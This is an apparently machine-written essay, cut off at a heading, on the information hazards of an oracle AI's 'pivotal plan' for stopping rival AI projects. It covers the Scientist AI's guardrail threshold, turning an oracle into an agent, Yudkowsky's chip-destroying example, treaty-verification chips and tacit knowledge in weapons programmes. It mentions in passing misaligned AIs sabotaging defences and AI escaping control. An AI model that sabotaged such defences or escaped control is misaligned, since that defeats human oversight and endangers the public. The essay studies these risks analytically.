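# Information hazards in an oracle AI's plan for stopping rival AI projects

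## What is a pivotal plan, and how can its text be a hazard?

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system that answers questions and takes no other action in the world. Researchers have long discussed oracles as a cautious way to use a machine much more intelligent than its makers, because people read the answers and decide for themselves what to do. Suppose that several groups are racing to build AI that could escape human control. The owners of a safe oracle could ask it how to stop these rival projects. The answer would be a pivotal plan, a document containing a design, some code or a set of instructions that people could use to stop them.

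A pivotal plan can be accurate, workable and well meant, and still be dangerous, because people other than its owners can use it. An employee might leak it, a foreign intelligence service might steal it, or another laboratory might come up with the same plan independently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the general term "information hazards" for such risks.

### The Scientist AI

The best-known current design for an oracle is the Scientist AI, which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build it (Booth, *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*, 2025).

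The Scientist AI proposal is based on the view that current training methods give AI models goals by accident. A model that learns to imitate human writing picks up human drives, and if it is then rewarded for pleasing people, it acquires further goals that nobody chose. An agent combines intelligence with goals and affordances, meaning the range of actions open to it. The Scientist AI keeps the intelligence but has as few goals and affordances as possible. It is a non-agentic AI that models and predicts the world without pursuing goals of its own.

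The oracle's core is a predictor, a neural network that takes a statement *y* and some context *x* and returns the probability that *y* is true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines the predictor's target as the Bayesian posterior *P*ₙ(*y* | *x*), the probability that an ideal reasoner would assign after starting from a prior *P*₀ and updating on a dataset of *n* items. The dataset must separate what someone claimed from what is true, so a web page declaring the Earth flat counts as evidence about its author, and the predictor still has to infer the Earth's shape. Training must reward the predictor only for explaining that fixed dataset, never for what happens after somebody acts on an answer. The paper proves that, under stated assumptions, such training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, because serious deception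 would take coordinated errors across many answers and nothing in the training encourages them.

A guardrail checks each answer before it leaves the system. The predictor estimates the probability of harm if the system answers, *p*, and if it stays silent, *q*. The system withholds the answer when

log [*p* / (1 − *p*)] − log [*q* / (1 − *q*)] > α,

where α is a threshold that the operators set. If answering would raise the chance of harm from 1 to 5 per cent, the left-hand side comes to about 1.65 in natural logarithms, and a threshold of 1 would block the answer.

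A predictor outputs probabilities rather than steps, but it can easily be paired with a component that writes the steps. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes a generator that proposes hypotheses and arguments for the predictor to judge. The same setup could produce plans. The generator drafts candidates, the predictor estimates the chance that each would achieve the goal if people followed it, and the user reads the draft with the best score. Bengio described something close to this in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that runs a podcast. He said one can ask the predictor how likely an action is to achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal, and choose actions accordingly. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, recalled that critics had once objected to the proposal because this makes an oracle easy to turn into an agent. A pivotal plan does not require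 an agent, because people can carry out the steps the oracle writes.

### What its designers say about misuse

LawZero's proofs cover the machine's own motives but not those of its users, as the designers acknowledge. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues warned that bad actors could ask the system how to build a dangerous new weapon, and could turn the system into an unguarded agent by feeding back the result of each step. They proposed technical guardrails, security around the system, and law as remedies. The 2026 paper explicitly excludes deliberate harmful use of an honest predictor from its safety argument, as does LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement for general readers.

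Fornasiere and colleagues conclude that access will need to be restricted and regulated. Their public version of the system would accept only factual questions and bar questions about how agents behave, such as what an expert chemist would do in the user's position. Another copy of the system would filter out requests likely to cause serious harm. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could do damage "in the wrong hands for political reasons", which is why LawZero has recruited a prominent board alongside its researchers.

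Most of these safeguards act before the answer is released, and the guardrail cannot control what happens to the answer afterwards. The guardrail compares answering with silence, but when the request is for a pivotal plan, silence may be dangerous too. Suppose the predictor estimates a 30 per cent chance that a rival project causes a catastrophe if nobody intervenes, and a 10 per cent chance if the plan is released. The left-hand side of the inequality is then negative, and a guardrail that counts only that catastrophe releases the plan. If the predictor also counted the harm from stolen copies, *p* would be higher, perhaps high enough for the guardrail to refuse. The outcome therefore depends on which harms the operators tell the system to count, and on a threshold that Bengio describes as a choice for society.

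### Why anyone would ask for such a plan

The usual objection to safe but limited AI is that it doesn't stop anyone else from building dangerous AI. In *AGI Ruin*, an essay listing his reasons for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) wrote that a sponge is also very safe, but building one does not stop a careless competitor from destroying the world six months later. He expected five more groups to be able to destroy the world within two years of the leading group. The Scientist AI is more open to this objection than most designs. Introducing the interview with Bengio, Wiblin said the biggest practical objection to the Scientist AI had until recently been that the world wants agents and it is not one. He added that critics also fear it will arrive too late to matter.

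Bengio's 2025 paper lists profit, military competition and wishful thinking among the forces driving the AI race, and concedes that regulations and treaties can reduce the danger from hostile actors but cannot remove it. It proposes using the Scientist AI to find out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent, which might then defend humanity against a rogue one. More recently, Bengio has argued for a coalition of governments that would develop AI jointly under a treaty whose terms each could verify, and LawZero has begun work on agents built around the honest predictor. Planning how to halt rival projects is not among the three main uses the 2025 paper foresees for the Scientist AI: scientific research, guardrails for other AI systems and research on safer AI.

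Yudkowsky demands that whoever leads in AI perform a "pivotal act". That might still be possible without an AI agent, because an oracle could supply the plan and people could carry it out.

The term "pivotal act" comes from a 2015 entry on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* quotes the entry's definition, "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The entry also warns against applying the term too broadly. An AI that only proved theorems would advance mathematics, which might help AI safety, but this would be one contribution among many and would not settle the outcome. *AGI Ruin* uses the term more narrowly, for an act that prevents other people from building an AI that destroys the world. Yudkowsky's usual example was destroying the world's AI chips, though he said he did not advocate it. He denied that any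 act weak enough to be harmless would be sufficient.

Some people now use "pivotal act" more loosely, for anything that delays advanced AI by a few years or decades. In the comments on *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, one defender of the concept agreed that a delay could qualify if it came with a second plan for turning the time gained into lasting safety. Another commenter wanted to drop the term, arguing that the safety of a nuclear power station comes mostly from many layers of precaution and only occasionally from a heroic rescue. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* distinguishes an act that a single institution imposes from a process in which several states and companies each bring about part of the same change.

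An intermediate definition is enough for discussing leaked plans: a pivotal act is an action that has a large and lasting good effect on humanity's future by stopping rival projects from causing catastrophe. The dispute over the definition affects how much good a plan could do more than how much harm. For example, a plan that only delayed every rival by five years might not meet Arbital's definition, but it would still be well worth stealing.

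### Information hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The restriction to true information suits an honest oracle's plan, since a false plan would be of little use to a thief. Of the about thirty types Bostrom lists, four matter for a pivotal plan. The last column of the table applies them to the plan, with "holder" meaning a person or body with authorised access.

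| Type | Where the risk lies | Bostrom's example | With a pivotal plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data hazard | Specific details | A blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon | The text itself |
| Idea hazard | A general idea, without the details | The demonstration that a nuclear bomb is possible | Knowledge that a workable plan exists, or of its general approach |
| Attention hazard | Emphasis on one item among many already known | Public concern about viral attacks, which points an enemy towards viruses | A hint about which familiar technology the plan relies on |
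| Signalling hazard | What people's conduct reveals about them | A scholar whose choice of a topic popular with cranks makes him look like one | Unusual purchases, hiring or secrecy that give a holder away |

A vault protects data, but it does much less against the other hazards in the table and can make them worse. Bostrom observed that an adversary who notices an effort to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable and invest more in finding it. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

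Bostrom's discussion of military research comes closest to the case of a pivotal plan. A state that develops a new weapon may later face it in war because spies obtained the blueprints or the general idea spread. Bostrom granted that a leader in technology can sometimes stay a few steps ahead by producing a steady stream of discoveries, but he described conditions under which this backfires. If secrets leak faster the further ahead the leader gets, more research only brings both sides more destructive weapons sooner. A country already far superior in conventional arms might therefore have been unwise to rush to the fission bomb. The owners of a pivotal plan hope for a single decisive step instead of a long lead, so the comparison applies best to the period after the plan is written and before it succeeds.

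### The argument in premises

The danger at issue is how other people could use a plan that works. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a dialogue about asking an honest oracle for ambitious plans, raises a separate concern, that the plan might contain a hidden flaw. Any harm the text might do to its own readers is also a separate matter. The argument below assumes that the oracle is honest, that the plan would do what it promises, and that its authors mean to follow it.

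1. A pivotal plan must work against capable people who resist it.
2. A text works for whoever has the means to follow it.
3. Copies of a text cost almost nothing, and nobody can recall them.
4. Therefore a pivotal plan is dangerous whatever its authors intend.

The case for premise 1 comes from Yudkowsky, who wrote that people cannot simply solve the problem of rival projects today because the other actors do not want it solved and are about as capable as those who would stop them. A method that overcomes a leading AI laboratory, possibly with a government behind it, would presumably also overcome many weaker targets. The exception would be a plan that rivals accept voluntarily, since it need not defeat anybody. Bengio hopes for something like this when he suggests that countries will agree on rules more easily once they can have the benefits of AI safely, and when he calls for research into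 ways of verifying treaties. Such a plan might be publishable, meaning that the world would be no worse off if everyone could read it. Whether every pivotal plan would be dangerous in the wrong hands therefore depends on whether a publishable plan could be strong enough to stop every rival.

Premise 2 rests on the fact that a plan's instructions do not include its authors' good intentions. An oracle would not add them. Bengio likens an honest predictor to a climate model, whose answers do not depend on whether they lead people to do something stupid, and they would not depend on whether the user is the plan's owner or a thief either. The phrase "has the means" is the premise's weak spot, because following a plan may take money, equipment and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down.

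Some plans may not be complete on paper. A commenter on the dialogue about oracles noted that a full plan for beating a chess grandmaster would be too large to write, since it would need a reply to every possible move. The sensible plan is to make one move, look at the board and ask again. If a pivotal plan had that form, a thief would need the oracle as well as the text. Premise 2 depends on whether a thief could carry out a stolen plan.

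The premise about copying looks the least doubtful of the three. Unlike stealing a weapon, copying a file leaves the original in place, so its owners may never learn of the theft. But easy copying matters only if somebody can access the file. That raises the practical questions of how a plan could leak, what protects it, and what risks each protection leaves.

Even perfect secrecy protects a result only until someone else finds it independently. If others would find it within months, secrecy delays its spread by only months. Developers have already had to judge how soon others would find real results, most recently the cryptography findings of December 2026, so part of the evidence is what happened when AI models found a result too dangerous to publish.

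In the conclusion, "dangerous" means only that the plan creates an information hazard, which leaves open whether the hazard outweighs the good the plan could do. Bostrom expressly left that kind of weighing out of his catalogue. A holder who acted at once and succeeded before anyone copied the plan might be right to take the risk. The conclusion may also be too narrow, because premise 3 concerns only copies, while the idea, attention and signalling hazards all suggest that the plan could be dangerous even if its text never leaks. The holder's intentions or government can change, and outsiders who learn only that a plan exists already know that one is worth searching for.

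## Would every pivotal plan be dangerous in the wrong hands?

An oracle asked how to stop rival projects could propose a weapon or a treaty. The claim that a pivotal plan must overcome people who resist it, and would therefore overcome weaker targets too, fits the weapon much better than the treaty. The table compares six kinds of plan, assuming a thief has the complete text and the means to follow it.

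| Plan | What a thief gains | Can it be confined to AI projects? | What it takes | Is there a defence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on AI hardware or software | A way into many other computers | Only by a check that a thief can remove | Skilled people and access to the targets | Yes, once suppliers know which flaws to repair |
| Break of widely used cryptography | The power to read secrets or forge signatures | No, because banks and governments use the same methods | Computing power, possibly a quantum computer | Replacing the broken method everywhere, which takes years |
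| New manufacturing technology | The ability to make weapons as well as goods | No | Materials and equipment, but very little if the machines copy themselves | Depends on the product, and there may be none at first |
| Mass persuasion campaign | A technique for changing minds on any subject | No, because a thief can change the message | Money and a way to reach the public | Partial, such as software that warns people of manipulation |
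| Method for verifying a treaty | Knowledge of what inspectors look for | Largely, if it checks AI chips | Cooperation from governments and chip makers | Inspectors can improve the method |
| Published solution to alignment | An AI that reliably obeys its owner | Yes | The ability to train advanced AI | None against a bad owner, beyond defences against powerful AI in general |

These plans differ most clearly in what confines their effects to AI projects. A method for counting AI chips affects only AI projects because of how it works, so stealing it would not help anyone attack a power station. A cyberattack needs an added check to confine it, such as code that looks for AI software before the attack begins. A thief can delete that check and use the rest of the attack on other targets.

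### Destroying the world's AI chips

In Yudkowsky's example, microscopic machines copy themselves, spread through the open air and melt every GPU, the type of chip used to train most advanced AI. He chose the example to show roughly how much power a pivotal act would need, and he thinks it slightly overstates the amount.

In a plan to destroy GPUs with self-copying machines, the machines must copy themselves from common materials, travel across the world and survive there, recognise GPUs and destroy them, and then stop. An attacker could use the methods for copying and travelling against any target. A mechanism that melts one kind of chip would presumably damage other equipment too. Only the part that recognises GPUs is specific to stopping AI projects, and even that is inexact, because the same chips run video games and scientific simulations. The instructions for stopping protect everybody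 else, so a careless attacker could leave them out.

The parts of the plan that limit the damage to its targets are also the difficult ones. Yudkowsky considers the act needlessly hard to carry out safely, because the machines would have to find their targets in a complicated world and leave everything else alone. An attacker who did not care what else melted could skip most of that work, so the stolen version would be easier to carry out than the original. He makes a similar point about AI systems' abilities, comparing them to a driver who has only driven red cars but could drive a blue one just as well.

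Some pivotal plans might be less useful to a thief. Yudkowsky says he has a different act in mind that would be easier to make safe, but he has not disclosed it, so others cannot check how much of the plan a thief could use.

### The case that power and danger go together

Yudkowsky argues that there is no "weak pivotal act", meaning something an AI could do while still too weak to be dangerous that would stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world a year later. He says nobody in his field has named one. If a modest measure were enough, people could take it today without advanced AI. Since they can't, stopping rival projects must take a capability that people don't have and couldn't work out themselves, and he thinks any such capability is dangerous. For example, a chatbot that posts well-argued scientific explanations on social media might improve public debate, but it wouldn't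 stop a competing laboratory. When someone suggests a harmless job for an advanced AI, such as reviewing the scientific literature, he asks why people don't start on it now.

This argument loses some force when applied to an oracle's plan. Yudkowsky was mainly asking whether an AI that performs the act could be safe, and an honest oracle would not perform it. The idea that the capability itself is dangerous still applies. Human researchers' failure to name a weak pivotal act is also poor evidence that a far more intelligent oracle would fail. The answer might be a huge amount of harmless work that people could do in principle but not in time, such as proving that the software running a country's power grid has no exploitable flaws. Yudkowsky does not rule this out entirely. He has said that if an AI that only proved theorems could somehow save the world, building it would immediately become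 the obvious priority.

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives a more general reason to expect power and danger to go together. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck, and adds that nobody can un-invent a technology.

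Bostrom's main illustration is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine", and soon afterwards he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. An atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery. Szilard could not have persuaded many physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. A ban on nuclear physics would have made students wonder about the reason for it. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, once bombs began destroying cities, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, executed people who hid them and put whole populations under surveillance.

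The vulnerable world hypothesis says that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines that condition by three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing crimes that almost everyone opposes.
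- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global problems when vital national interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Devastation means an event at least as bad as killing 15 per cent of the world's population or cutting global economic output by more than half for over a decade.

Easy nukes would make the world vulnerable because they are both very destructive and very easy to use. Bostrom notes that a more destructive technology could do the same even if it were harder to use. A plan that could stop every advanced AI project on Earth would be extremely powerful. If a thief could use that power to cause destruction, the plan might be a black ball even if following it took a skilled team several months.

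Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, it implies only that the urn contains at least one black ball, so a pivotal plan might still be white or grey. But an oracle would not draw at random. Nielsen (2023) argues in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that chance explores only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, while somebody who understands the subject can head straight for the dangerous ones. The lack of an accidental catastrophe so far therefore doesn't show that easy catastrophes are impossible. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, and would have no reason to fear one until they learned enough chemistry to start one that consumed everything in its path.

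Asking an oracle for a decisive advantage over every rival is a directed search of this kind. It might turn up what Nielsen calls "recipes for ruin", which are simple, easy to carry out and immensely destructive.

The oracle's owners might not recognise such a recipe. In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, a user asks a language model to design a fusion generator that is cheap and simple enough to build in a garage. The design works, the user shares it online, and the world soon has cheap, clean power. Nobody thinks to ask whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb. The model would have answered yes, but nothing in the request prompted it to say so. The essay concludes that a system is not safe if its safety depends on people asking the right questions. One commenter objected that the story is about a dangerous technology becoming available to everyone, not about a misaligned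 AI, but that makes it an even closer match for a leaked manufacturing plan.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs, computer hacking or any of the other usual examples. He also worried that reasoning from very unlikely extremes leads to bad policy. These doubts apply more to ordinary invention than to a plan that somebody has requested because it would be decisive.

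### The case for safer plans

Some plans might avoid the danger by dividing the work among many participants. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch gives the example of an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters can disable any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. Some states and companies would design the emitters, and others would install them in their own territory. Critch thinks this would be safer than a single act, partly because the world would change a piece at a time. A thief who copied the plan would gain little from its cooperative parts, which work only if the participants consent.

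Yudkowsky replied by asking who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He wrote that proposals sound less frightening when their details are vague. Another commenter argued that any detector complex enough to recognise rogue AI would probably be hackable, and that an attacker could stop it from raising the alarm.

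Critch's example combines a plan for making the internet more secure, which would help almost everyone who read it, with a plan for controlling the emitters, which would help anyone who wanted to disable other people's equipment. Critch did not claim that the example would be enough to make humanity safe, or that states and companies would manage to coordinate.

In his essay *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". This means giving priority to technologies that protect people, and favouring those that do not hand more power to a central authority. Such tools should be naturally better at building and protecting than at destroying, so that safety does not depend on good people being in charge. A tool that met this standard would usually be safe to publish.

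As Nielsen points out, the idea overlaps with Bostrom's older principle of slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, they are safer if they develop the defence against a weapon before the weapon itself.

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin applied his approach to a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and others, in which a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin estimated that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of four, quick warnings to infected people by a factor of three, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 18, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading.

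He was similarly hopeful about computer security. An attacker with exclusive use of a superintelligent bug finder would find many flaws at first, but developers with the same tool could find them before releasing their software. He proposed countering mass persuasion by giving people AI assistants loyal to them, and suggested that equipping politicians, officials and other decision-makers might be enough at first.

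Defences like these would reduce the value of a stolen plan. Nielsen observes that whether a recipe for ruin exists depends on the state of the world as well as the laws of physics. A germ's ability to cause a pandemic, for instance, depends on people's immune systems. Similarly, a stolen plan for a cyberattack would be much less useful if most important software had no flaws to exploit.

The oracle's plan might even be entirely defensive. A pivotal act has to stop rival projects from causing catastrophe, and it could do that by making the world hard to harm while the projects continued.

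The main objection is that the defences may not be available in time. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that protecting potential victims is better than hunting attackers when there is a choice. But he argued that there often isn't one, and that societies catch murderers because they cannot put everyone in body armour. He also expected defenders whose AI was six months behind the attacker's to lose. Tom Davidson replied that a six-month delay seemed acceptable, because an AI takeover would require years of physical construction. Yudkowsky asked why, if defence tends to stay ahead, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. Another objection, that misaligned AIs would be designing the defences and could sabotage them, does not apply to an honest oracle.

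Better designs would still face obstacles. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) argues that even powerful, well-behaved AIs could fail to stop dangerous ones, because attack may be easier than defence and people may not trust the good AIs enough to let them act. Funding is another obstacle. Nielsen notes that markets supply too little safety, since much of the benefit goes to people who have not paid for it. Some private support exists. According to 80,000 Hours, the startup incubator Entrepreneur First launched a programme for defensive technology companies after Buterin set out his ideas.

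### A test for a publishable plan

The natural way to judge whether publishing a plan would leave the world worse off is to compare the result with a world in which nobody has the plan. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that there is a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe if nobody intervenes. Publishing a plan might reduce the danger from rival projects to 10 per cent but add 25 percentage points of danger from everyone else who read it. The total would rise to 35 per cent, so publishing the plan would leave the world worse off.

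A publishable plan is also useful only if it still works after publication, since rival projects would read it and could prepare for it.

A cyberattack shows why both requirements matter. It would probably rely on zero-days, software flaws unknown to those who could fix them. Publishing the plan would reveal these flaws to suppliers and criminals alike, and criminals could exploit them until suppliers released patches and customers installed them. After that, the plan would be fairly harmless, but it would no longer stop anyone. A plan for finding and fixing flaws everywhere would pass the test, but it would not prevent a rival from training a dangerous AI.

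A break of widely used cryptography would do more harm, because replacing the broken method takes years. Until then, any reader with enough computing power could exploit the break. Post-quantum methods, which are designed to resist quantum computers, could replace the broken one only if the break did not affect them too.

A persuasion campaign might fail once people understood its methods, which would make the plan useless. If it still worked, people could use those methods to promote any other cause, which would make the plan dangerous.

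New manufacturing technology can't be considered safe to publish unless there is good reason to think that nobody could make weapons with it. The fusion generator shows how easily people could overlook a dangerous use. An honest oracle would partly solve this problem, because its owners could ask for the overall probability that publishing the design would lead to catastrophe without having to imagine each way it might happen. They would still need to define catastrophe well and trust a forecast about the behaviour of everyone on Earth.

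### Treaty verification

A method for verifying a treaty comes much closer to passing. *d/acc* describes one that would let the world pause AI development in an emergency. Every industrial AI chip would contain a secure component that stopped it from running without weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them independent of the military. The same signatures would authorise every chip, so nobody could exempt a favoured user from a pause. Buterin wants to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years.

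Publishing this design would do little harm, because its security depends mainly on the signing keys, which are not part of the text. Someone who stole all three keys could keep chips running through a pause, and someone who blocked one of the bodies from signing could cause a pause. Readers of the design would learn where to look for weaknesses. But a good verification method has to work against cheats who know how it works, since a government is unlikely to sign a treaty without understanding how others will check on it.

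The method would not stop a project that refuses to cooperate. Verification can reveal that a country has broken a promise but cannot compel it to make one, and participating manufacturers would have to supply the secure chips. Buterin considers military projects the main source of risk and expects them to press for exemptions. He also calls the pause a stopgap because he thinks laptops will probably match today's supercomputers in about five years. Yudkowsky likewise argues that restraint by the most powerful actors only postpones the danger unless progress in both hardware and software stops everywhere.

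Verification could still reduce the number of projects that refuse to stop. Some governments might refuse only because they fear that others would cheat. To deal with the rest, the signatories could refuse to sell them chips or threaten to attack their data centres. The more the plan relied on such threats, the more useful it would be to an aggressive state that stole it.

### A published solution to alignment

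Alignment is the problem of making an AI reliably do what its makers intend. If a solution were published, developers who would otherwise have caused a catastrophe by accident could use it to avoid one, without any agreement between governments.

However, they might decline to use it. Kokotajlo expects that aligning an AI would set a company back by more than three months, which is a long time in a close race. An oracle could help by finding a faster method, and most developers would presumably adopt one that caused no delay, since an AI that disobeys its owner has little commercial value. But publishing the method would not compel anyone to use it, and if a single project ignored it and built an uncontrollable AI, everyone else would have to rely on defences that Byrnes thinks could easily fail.

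A developer with bad intentions might welcome the alignment method, because an AI aligned with its owner would also carry out its owner's crimes. The method might also help developers who are only reckless, by showing them how to build more powerful systems. *My response to AI 2027* supports alignment research except when it turns into work on making AI more capable. Yudkowsky imagines researchers receiving a textbook from a hundred years in the future that contains all the simple ideas that work in practice, and he estimates that they could then build an aligned superintelligence in about six months. If everyone had that textbook, every developer with enough computing power might be six months away from superintelligence.

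The owners of an oracle could therefore ask for something narrower, such as a way to check whether a finished AI is safe. This would teach readers less about how to build one, but some could still use failed checks to improve their systems. Whether an alignment method would be dangerous in the wrong hands depends on how far its advice on safety can be separated from advice on building powerful AI, and nobody yet knows how far that is possible.

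The owners might publish a verification method and an alignment method, and keep secret a smaller plan for stopping the few projects that refused both. That plan would still have to defeat its targets, so anyone able to carry it out would have reason to steal it.

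## Could a thief carry out a stolen plan?

The main objection to calling a plan dangerous is that having the complete text doesn't make someone able to carry it out. A thief would still need people who can follow it, along with the materials, equipment and money it calls for. If those are hard enough to get, even a very powerful plan might be of little use to the thief.

### What a blueprint leaves out

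The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi developed this objection by studying how people design nuclear weapons. Anyone can copy the explicit knowledge in physics textbooks, but building a weapon also takes tacit knowledge. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), they compare tacit knowledge to knowing how to ride a bicycle. Most people can ride one, but few can say how they do it, and nobody teaches a child to ride with a list of instructions. They predict that a well-read person who attempts a delicate experiment from written instructions alone will fail at first, and will learn slowly if at all.

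MacKenzie's longer account of the research, in *Knowing Machines*, describes how badly physicists underestimated the practical work of building the first atomic bombs. Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize, advised a colleague not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought assembling a bomb would be easy once the nuclear fuel was available. The first plans provided for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be trivial.

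Experience did not make this skill much easier to write down. By the late 1980s American designers had computer programs of up to a million lines to simulate explosions, but they told MacKenzie and Spinardi that they still relied on judgement to decide which results to trust. One designer had tried to put everything he knew into a secret textbook and given up. A new designer needed about five years to become useful, and the country had only about fifty good ones. When the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, its staff could read the diagrams and data from Los Alamos, but their first two bombs still failed. One of the explosions was too weak to destroy its test tower.

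Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Livermore's designers had tried something new instead of copying Los Alamos. The designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed also had a reason to stress how much their work depended on experience, since many weapons scientists were resisting a ban on nuclear tests. They worked on highly refined weapons in which small errors mattered, and MacKenzie accepts that simpler designs tolerate more error. He also reports that other countries' first tests all seem to have succeeded, although most of those countries had little contact with anyone who had built a bomb before. MacKenzie and Spinardi warned that people prepared to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly. A thief might also settle for a crude version of a pivotal plan, especially if the refinements were there to protect bystanders.

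Biological weapons programmes provide more examples of failure. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2015), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argues that such weapons are slow and expensive to develop and rarely meet expectations, however much a programme spends. The book draws on the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes and on Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group that tried to make biological weapons. The physician Amesh Adalja used to struggle when audiences asked why nobody had carried out a large biological attack if the weapons were so easy to make. In his review of the book, *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, Adalja (2015) says he found its answer convincing.

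Her earlier article, *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), argues that problems of skill and organisation held back small and large programmes alike, and covert ones most of all, because secrecy stops people from sharing what they learn. Someone working from a stolen plan would usually have to hide the work, so they could not advertise for specialists or ask outsiders for advice, and they might have to keep members of the same team apart.

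The historian Michael Dennis reviewed the nuclear cases for a CIA journal in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013). He concludes that a programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but that the lack of it is unlikely to stop a determined state. The length of that delay matters a great deal for a pivotal plan.

### What the Soviet Union gained from its spies

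In the best-documented theft of a plan for a decisive technology, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch of the American plutonium bomb, with measurements and a detailed description, in June 1945, a few weeks before the first nuclear test. A second spy at Los Alamos, Ted Hall, also passed on information about the design. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, already had a team working on its own design, but decided that copying the American one would be safer.

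The copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. Khariton first asked for 70 people but needed many times that number. According to MacKenzie, Khariton later recalled that the stolen documents had not greatly reduced the experimental work, because his team had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. Engineering was the hardest part, and the project had to bring in experienced engineers from industry to lead that work.

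Much of the delay in building the Soviet bomb came from causes unrelated to skill. The historian David Holloway says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that the Soviet Union did not know in August 1945 where it would get its uranium. By 1951 the nuclear project employed more than 600,000 people. About 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory and the plants that produced nuclear fuel, and most of the rest mined or searched for uranium or worked in construction. A fault closed the first production reactor for a year. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, had originally promised a bomb by 1947.

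The Soviet leaders also had to decide whether to believe their spies' reports. A British report showing that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, and nobody acted on it. Germany was advancing on the city, but Holloway adds that Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap because the information was too good. Later, Kurchatov could not tell most of his scientists where his ideas came from, so they had to derive the results again. A thief who stole a pivotal plan would also have to decide whether to trust it. Its owners would know that an honest oracle had written it, but the thief might suspect that they had left a false plan for spies to find.

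Historians' estimates of the time saved are modest. Physics Today's *Klaus Fuchs* puts it at a year or two, and History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites an estimate of six months to two years. Holloway judged in *Stalin and the Bomb* that without espionage the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952, instead of 1949. Michael Gordin has suggested that the stolen data took so much work to check that they may have saved no time, though they certainly reduced the uncertainty. If the project took four years with the documents and would have taken four and a half to six without them, the theft saved between a ninth and a third of the time.

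A stolen pivotal plan might save a thief decades if only a superintelligent oracle could have devised it. Espionage saved Soviet physicists only a year or two, partly because they were already so good. Before the German invasion in 1941, Khariton and a colleague had calculated roughly how much fuel a bomb would need.

Pakistan's experience suggests that a plan may do little to help a country with less expertise. According to news reports cited by Dennis, China gave Pakistan the blueprints for a bomb in 1982, along with enough enriched uranium for two. This help seems to have hardly sped up Pakistan's work, since its scientists still had to learn how to build a bomb. A lack of expertise doesn't explain Britain's pace as easily. Some of its scientists had worked on the original bomb at Los Alamos, yet its first test came in 1952, five years after its own programme began. Experienced people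 evidently could not make up for everything else a bomb programme needed.

### Who benefits most from leaked knowledge

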